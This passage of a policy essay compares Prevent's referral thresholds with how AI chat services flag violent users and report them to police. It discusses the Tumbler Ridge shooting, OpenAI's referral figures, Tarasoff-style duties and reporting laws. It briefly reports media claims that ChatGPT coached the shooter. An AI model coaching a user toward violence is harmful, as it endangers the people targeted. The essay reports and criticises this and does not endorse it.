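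The existing test covered Rudakubana, so the police did not need a lower threshold to keep his case open. By the time they first assessed him, he had attacked a pupil while carrying a knife, searched for school shootings and approved of a bombing. Very few of the other 3,076 people can have done all that. Using the existing test better would have had far fewer drawbacks than introducing a new one. Officers could have examined his devices, spelled his name correctly and read the three referrals together.

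Some reforms take this approach. An inspector must now approve closing a repeat referral that has not gone forward, which the UK government says will prevent officers from missing cumulative risk. Jenkyn suggested considering a broader change, from "reasonable grounds to believe" to "reasonable grounds to suspect". That would lower the evidence needed in every case, including those in which a boy has only expressed an opinion.

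Fear has lowered the threshold for referral without any change in the law. After the attack, officers in several regions told Anderson about "better safe than sorry" referrals, some below any reasonable threshold. A teacher has good reason to refer a boy who is probably harmless, because he and his family bear most of the consequences of a mistaken referral, while she may have to explain to an inquiry why she didn't refer someone who later killed.

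### Consent, records and refusal

The usual defence of a low threshold is that Channel is voluntary. On Mill's view, anyone may offer the 17-year-old a mentor at any level of risk, provided he can refuse without penalty. Most practitioners told Anderson that consent was essential to the programme. Consent also limits the damage from false positives, because a harmless person can decline.

But the school can refer the boy without his agreement, and the police can check their records and collect information about him before anyone asks whether he wants help. Under data protection law, agencies may share confidential information without consent for purposes such as preventing terrorism or serious harm. Because he is 17, the panel later asks his parents for formal consent, though he can still stay silent in every session.

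Refusing help does not necessarily end official interest in him either. According to the Home Office, the police then manage any remaining risk and may move the case to a police-led partnership. This makes sense if he has threatened someone. But a boy who has only praised attackers may face more contact with the police for refusing a mentor, and that prospect is enough to make some families accept.

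A referral also creates a record. Police keep the data for six years after they close a case, or longer for a policing purpose. Channel records last for six years after the 12-month review. The information can go to MI5, the domestic intelligence service, if national security requires it and the legal conditions are met. A referral does not create a criminal record, and participation in Channel does not appear on the checks that employers make. Anderson says it should normally have no effect on a person's education or career.

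Those protections make the record less harmful than many people fear, but a pupil who has heard that teachers report people to counter-terrorism police may still stop asking difficult questions in class. Anderson accepts that mistrust of the programme can discourage free expression whether or not the mistrust is justified. A boy who expects his teacher to report him is also unlikely to tell her what he thinks of the attackers, so she may lose her best opportunity to discuss it with him.

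Anyone setting a threshold for support should therefore count the burden of referrals. In the latest figures there were about ten referrals for every person who accepted help. If each referral imposes a burden of 0.2 units through worry, police checks and a record, ten referrals add 2 units to the 1 unit for mentoring, making 3 units for each person who accepts. With the other figures from the mentoring example unchanged, the break-even probability rises from 0.5 per cent to 1.5 per cent. The calculation ignores any benefit to people whom the police direct to other services, which Anderson says happened in most of the cases closed before reaching a panel in 2023–24.

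Someone who objects to a referral can complain to the Standards and Compliance Unit, which the government set up after Shawcross's review, or go to court. Neither route lets them contest the referral before the police record it. The Independent Prevent Commissioner, now Tim Jacques, oversees the whole system. Prevent Watch's *The Home Office marks its own homework* (2026) argues that his revised terms of reference, which the Home Office wrote, do not make him independent.

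The Children's Commissioner, Dame Rachel de Souza, has proposed separating the offer of help from the counter-terrorism referral. Local safeguarding teams would assess the children schools now send to Prevent and direct each to suitable support. A low threshold would be easier to defend under this arrangement, because a worried teacher could ask for help without suggesting that a pupil might become a terrorist. But the teams would include counter-terrorism police, so the 17-year-old's parents would still have reason to ask who kept the notes.

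## How AI chat services apply a threshold

A company that runs an AI chat service may have hundreds of millions of users, and it knows each of them almost entirely from what they type, whereas a teacher who refers a pupil to Prevent has met the pupil. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, sorts users in stages much as Prevent does, but its stages mostly lead to a restriction or a call to the police, while Prevent's lead to an offer of help.

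### From a flagged chat to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the process. Software first scans what people write and how they behave, using tools such as classifiers and lists of blocked material. Trained staff then review the flagged chat, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, because software can miss what a person meant. They may dismiss the case, pass it on or ban the user. In a small number of cases, staff investigate further and assess the overall risk against structured criteria.

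| Step | Test | What happens to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Possible sign of a broken rule or of harm | Staff may read his chats |
| Human review | He has broken a rule, or may carry out violence | Dismissal, ban or investigation |
| Ban | A serious enough breach of the rules | He loses his accounts but can appeal |
| Investigation | Signs of potentially serious real-world harm | Staff assess how dangerous he is |
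| Police referral | "Imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | OpenAI notifies the police |

Staff can ban a user for how they have used ChatGPT without judging them likely to hurt anyone, whereas a referral depends on what the user may do next. OpenAI's description does not list the structured criteria or give a probability at which a risk becomes credible.

If the 17-year-old told ChatGPT that the attackers were brave, software might flag the chat. A reviewer would find an opinion but no plan, and the teenager would probably hear nothing about it. A reviewer would worry more if he asked how the attackers had got past the guards, though a history student might ask the same question.

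The number of reviewers matters as much as the wording of the test, because a rule about imminent harm is of little use if the harm happens before anyone reads the chat. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Jesse Van Rootselaar, a resident of Tumbler Ridge, Canada, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI's software flagged the account, staff reviewed it, and about a dozen of them debated whether to tell the police. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that some thought the chats pointed to real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the authorities.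 The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to a secondary school, where she killed five children and a teacher before killing herself (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed.

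OpenAI's vice-president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that, from what reviewers could see in June, they "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. In April the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

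OpenAI's reviewers may have applied their rule correctly, since an attack eight months away is not "imminent" in the usual sense. Eight people died, so if the reviewers did follow the rule, the rule itself may be at fault. In the Southport case, by contrast, the existing test already covered the killer, but the police misapplied it.

OpenAI reported only imminent risks because, according to The Standard, it believed broader alerts could cause unintended harm. Many people describe shootings to a chatbot because they are writing a thriller or are briefly angry, and a visit from armed police is dangerous in itself. But the company had already judged these chats serious enough for a ban, which stopped it from seeing more evidence on that account. It also told nobody who could have found out more, such as the police, who could have asked whether there were guns in the house.

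Nobody can say whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack. They might have visited, found no crime and left. Media reports in September 2026 suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). If those reports are right, OpenAI's first failure was ChatGPT's responses to her, and a referral could only have limited the damage.

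### Target, means and timing

OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria some months before O'Leary's letter. A reviewer no longer needs to find the target, the means and the timing of an attack in the chat, because a person may be close to violence without discussing these details. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today.

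The change is sensible because people planning an attack don't need to tell a chatbot the date, but it also weakens the word "imminent". If the June account showed an imminent risk, then either an attack could have come within days but didn't, or a harm eight months away can count as imminent. Ferzan criticized governments for using the word in the second way, by calling distant threats "always imminent" to justify a war.

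O'Leary's assurance has the same weakness as the backward-looking tests of TRAP-18, because she already knew that the user had become a murderer. A more informative figure would be the number of other accounts OpenAI banned for violence in June 2025 that also meet the new criteria. The change would add few police referrals if only five do. If 5,000 do, OpenAI would be sending the police to thousands of people, nearly all of whom have since hurt nobody.

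### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It also announced new restrictions, described in *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out, whatever their reason for asking. It will be able to end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If ChatGPT ends several chats for this reason, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account.

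Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems even if nothing in their chats suggests violence. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence. The company is working on a similar alert for suspensions.

Under these changes, the 17-year-old could still ask how an attack had affected the victims' families, but he could not ask for a reconstruction of it. If he kept returning to the attackers, ChatGPT might end the chat, although he had broken no law and threatened nobody. "Fixating" is a much lower threshold than "imminent and credible", which is reasonable because the measure is much milder. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not define the warning signs it looks for, so he could not know in advance which questions would count.

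OpenAI promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and another every six months. The announcement did not commit the company to any particular figures, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

### Why nobody can work out the error rate

Calculating the share of referrals that were false positives would require knowing how many of those 200 people would have hurt someone if left alone. OpenAI has not said how many the police arrested, charged or cleared. Those figures would not be enough anyway, because police sometimes arrest harmless people and cannot observe the attacks they prevent. Calculating the share of dangerous users that OpenAI missed would also require a count of attackers who had used ChatGPT but were never referred.

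The published figure of 200 referrals does not show how accurately OpenAI identifies dangerous users. Suppose ChatGPT has 500 million users, and 1 in 100,000 of them would commit serious violence in a year. That makes 1,250 dangerous users in an average quarter. If all 200 referrals were correct, OpenAI missed 84 per cent of them. If only two were correct, it missed nearly all of them, and 99 per cent of the people it reported were harmless.

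Even if every referral was a mistake, OpenAI wrongly reported only about 1 in 2.5 million users that quarter. This rate should reassure an ordinary user, but it doesn't show how many of the reported users were dangerous, which is what someone the police have just visited would want to know.

OpenAI's threshold also appears to be higher than Prevent's. At this rate, and with the same assumed number of users, OpenAI would report about 1 user in 625,000 each year, while Prevent receives roughly one referral a year for every 6,000 people. Prevent's lower threshold is easier to defend if a referral leads to an offer of mentoring than if it mostly leads to a police record.

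For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data and 126,597 reports about child sexual exploitation that OpenAI sent to the American clearing house for such material. The second number is much larger partly because an illegal image is usually evidence of a crime that has already happened, while a violent chat is only evidence about what someone may do.

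### Fifty-four days in Brazil

OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports in support. One, which Rijo summarizes, came from a Kyrgyz news site that cited the BBC. It described a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil, whom the authorities accused of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

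The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt through his lawyer, who argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages and not ChatGPT's replies. If the dates are right, his detention began around 20 June, so he was not one of the 200 people in the third-quarter figure.

"I would do it on Sunday" could be fiction or a real plan, depending on whether it answers a question about a short story or about a real child. Investigators who have only one side of the conversation can't tell which.

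On the other hand, the alleged victim was a particular child, and few people would want a company to keep such messages to itself. The Cambridge index counts a killing as 5,475 days. If detaining the man was certain to prevent a killing, the break-even rule would justify holding him for 54 days when the probability that he would kill was about 1 per cent. Of every 100 men detained on that basis, 99 would not have killed anyone. Slobogin's scale would require more than an even chance. The case shows that a referral can lead to a long detention, but not that this one prevented a murder, because the man may never have intended one.

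### Reporting a user and changing his mind

An AI company exercises preemptive influence when it designs replies to calm a user down or talk him out of violence, or sends him to someone else who will try. Reporting him to the police is not preemptive influence, because its purpose is to let them stop him, whatever he continues to believe. Closing his account isn't either, nor is ending a chat merely to deny him information.

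O'Leary wrote that OpenAI's models should emphasize de-escalation when users are in distress or pursuing something prohibited, and direct them to local help. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* reports that a newer method, which gives the model a summary of safety-related context from the user's chats, improved safe responses by 52 per cent in cases involving harm to others. That figure measures ChatGPT's responses, not whether anyone became less dangerous.

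The summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A user who doesn't know that a summary is shaping the replies can't correct its mistakes. This makes the influence less open than an argument with a teacher, who would tell the 17-year-old what she had heard about him.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay ThroughLine, a start-up in New Zealand, to connect users with crisis support when the companies' software detects a risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder. ThroughLine keeps a list of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. Free Malaysia Today's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism*, published on 13 April 2026, reports that ThroughLine has proposed a similar service for deradicalisation, to which people who show violent extremist tendencies "could" in future be directed. It would probably combine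 a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental health services.

In April, ThroughLine was testing the technology and had set no release date. It was discussing guidance with the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism that began after the 2019 mosque shootings. OpenAI confirmed that it works with ThroughLine but did not commit to using the new tool.

The controlled trials of AI persuasion give some reason to think such a chatbot could change beliefs, but none has shown that it would prevent violence. Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, thought success might depend on how good the follow-up was and where the chatbot sent people. That is plausible, because Britain's Channel programme accepted Ali Harbi Ali promptly but then gave him only one mentoring session.

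ThroughLine had not decided whether the service would alert the authorities about dangerous users. If the 17-year-old can close the window and nobody will report what he says, using the chatbot is voluntary, and on Mill's view it can be offered to him however low his risk is. If his answers may go to the police, he has a good reason to tell it nothing, and hiding that possibility would deceive him about something that could lead to his being taken into custody.

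It is also unclear how companies should judge a chatbot's replies to extremists. The Christchurch Call Foundation's Elevate benchmark covers 11 chatbots and decides their results by a majority vote of its assessors. The assessors disagreed about thresholds, as Channel panels do, and a majority vote doesn't resolve that disagreement. If two assessors think a user has said something alarming and a third thinks he is only angry, the chatbot gets the same verdict as it would if all three had agreed.

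### Anthropic and Google

Other companies have made looser public commitments about the police. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has reserved the right in its privacy policy to disclose personal data when it judges this necessary to protect someone's health or safety. Google's policy on government requests allows the company to give an agency information if it reasonably believes that doing so can prevent a death or serious physical injury.

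Neither statement requires the harm to be imminent, so both permit disclosure earlier than OpenAI's test does. But they only permit disclosure, whereas OpenAI's policy is to notify the police when its test is met, and the public can hold it to that commitment. The family of someone killed by a Claude or Gemini user could not easily show that either company had broken such a commitment.

The companies also differ on ending conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive chats, but instructed them not to do so when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. OpenAI's new safeguard ends chats because the user seems to be fixating on harming someone. Both rules could apply to the same user, and they rest on opposite guesses about whether ending the chat makes that user more or less dangerous.

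### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him, thought he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her in October.

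Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. It also held that a patient's right to confidentiality ends when the patient endangers others.

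A chat company has a weaker relationship with its users than a therapist has with patients, because it has hundreds of millions of users and no human reads most of their chats. But OpenAI's staff had read Van Rootselaar's chats and argued about them, so the company was closer to Poddar's psychologist than to a telephone company that carries a threat without listening. The family of a girl who was badly injured in the shooting has sued OpenAI for negligence, and the court may have to decide how similar the company's position was to the psychologist's.

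Later law narrowed the duty, which helps OpenAI. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had said that he would kill some child in his neighbourhood. The county released him without a warning, and he killed a boy within a day. The same court found no duty to warn, because he had not threatened an identifiable person. OpenAI's revised criteria are stricter on the company than this rule, because they do not require a user to reveal the target.

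Canadian law treats imminence more flexibly. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to reveal an accused man's plan to kidnap and kill prostitutes in one district of Vancouver, although the psychiatrist had learned of it while working for the man's lawyer. The court considered how clear, serious and imminent the danger was. It accepted that a threat could be urgent even if the harm was some way off, and that the potential victims could be a group. This is closer than the American law on speech to what OpenAI now seems to mean by "imminent". The Canadian test still requires a clear threat, and a few violent scenarios may not amount to one.

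A legal duty would also change how much companies read and report. A company that is liable only for dangers it has noticed can protect itself by reading fewer conversations. If it is also liable for dangers it should have noticed, it can protect itself by reporting almost everyone its software flags, since a wrongly reported user is less likely to sue than a victim's family. A legislature could reduce this over-reporting by shielding companies from liability if they follow a reasonable published procedure, even when they make a mistake.

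### New laws on reporting

Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require AI chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) quotes Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs a Canadian AI safety organization, as saying that the bill's effectiveness depends on how the details are worked out. The risk threshold depends almost entirely on those details, because a "responsible" company could report every user who describes a shooting, or only those who name a school.

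British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but had wanted more (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September, after the reports about coaching, she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney promised Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but Karadeglija notes it was unclear whether he meant the existing bill or a new one.

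The European Union has a reporting duty with a lower threshold. Under Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, a company that hosts users' content must promptly tell the authorities if it learns of anything that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including a likely future crime that is not imminent. Lawyers can dispute whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content. If it does, OpenAI's own test may be too strict to be lawful in Europe.

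None of these measures would require a company to change anyone's mind. Even a crisis protocol could consist of giving users a telephone number to call. A law requiring companies to deradicalise their users would be much harder to reconcile with freedom of thought, because the state would be ordering a private firm to do what it may do itself only by open persuasion.

### Privacy and the loss of candour

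People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and some use them as they might a diary, to work out what they think. Shaheed reported the argument that such writing deserves the same absolute protection as thought. On that view, the first intrusion occurs when the service scans a conversation, before any reviewer reads it. Scanning affects every user, although only about one in a million is referred.

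Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports that people read ChatGPT prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to help improve OpenAI's models. A company may therefore argue that users have little privacy left to lose. But a stranger who reads a confession to improve a product does not send it to the police, so users may reasonably accept that kind of reading and still object to reading that could get them reported.

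William Clark, who dissented in *Tarasoff*, thought that a duty to warn would increase violence because patients would stop confiding in therapists, and some who could have been treated would go on to hurt people. The economist Griffin Edwards found some support for this in 2014, when he compared American states over time and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims had raised homicides by about 5 per cent. The estimate is not conclusive, because states that pass such laws may differ in other ways. A chatbot is not a therapist, but its users could also stop confiding in it if they thought it might report them, and some who could have been helped might go on to hurt people.

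Suppose chatbots talk 20 would-be attackers a year out of violence, and fear of the police makes a quarter of them stop confiding. Referrals would then have to prevent five attacks a year to make up for the loss. Nobody knows the real numbers, and OpenAI's referral count doesn't show whether referrals prevent more attacks than they lead to by discouraging people from confiding.

### Leaving the user without help

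ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, a former youth worker, has a related objection to cutting people off. He told Free Malaysia Today that if someone discloses a crisis to an AI and it shuts down the conversation, "no one knows that happened", and the person may still have no support. The same article cites a 2025 New York University study, which found that heavier moderation had driven sympathisers of militant groups to less regulated services such as Telegram.

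Van Rootselaar's case supports him up to a point. She kept using ChatGPT through a second account, and the ban did not alert anyone who might have helped. A service that bans a user without a referral is treating that user as too dangerous to keep but not dangerous enough to report. That may be right for someone who writes abusive messages, but it is an odd conclusion about someone whose chats led a dozen employees to discuss calling the police.

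The objection is weaker if the chatbot has been making things worse. A man who rehearses an attack every night with a chatbot that plays along is better off without it, and the people around him are safer. If ChatGPT did coach the shooter, ending those conversations earlier would have been better even if nobody had offered her anything else.

Companies can also restrict a chatbot's answers without ending the conversation. OpenAI says that when recent chats show warning signs, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information someone could misuse. It could refuse to tell the 17-year-old how the attackers planned their route and still ask him why he admires them. It could also tell him plainly that it thinks he is wrong, and give him the number of a helpline whose staff do not report callers for their opinions.
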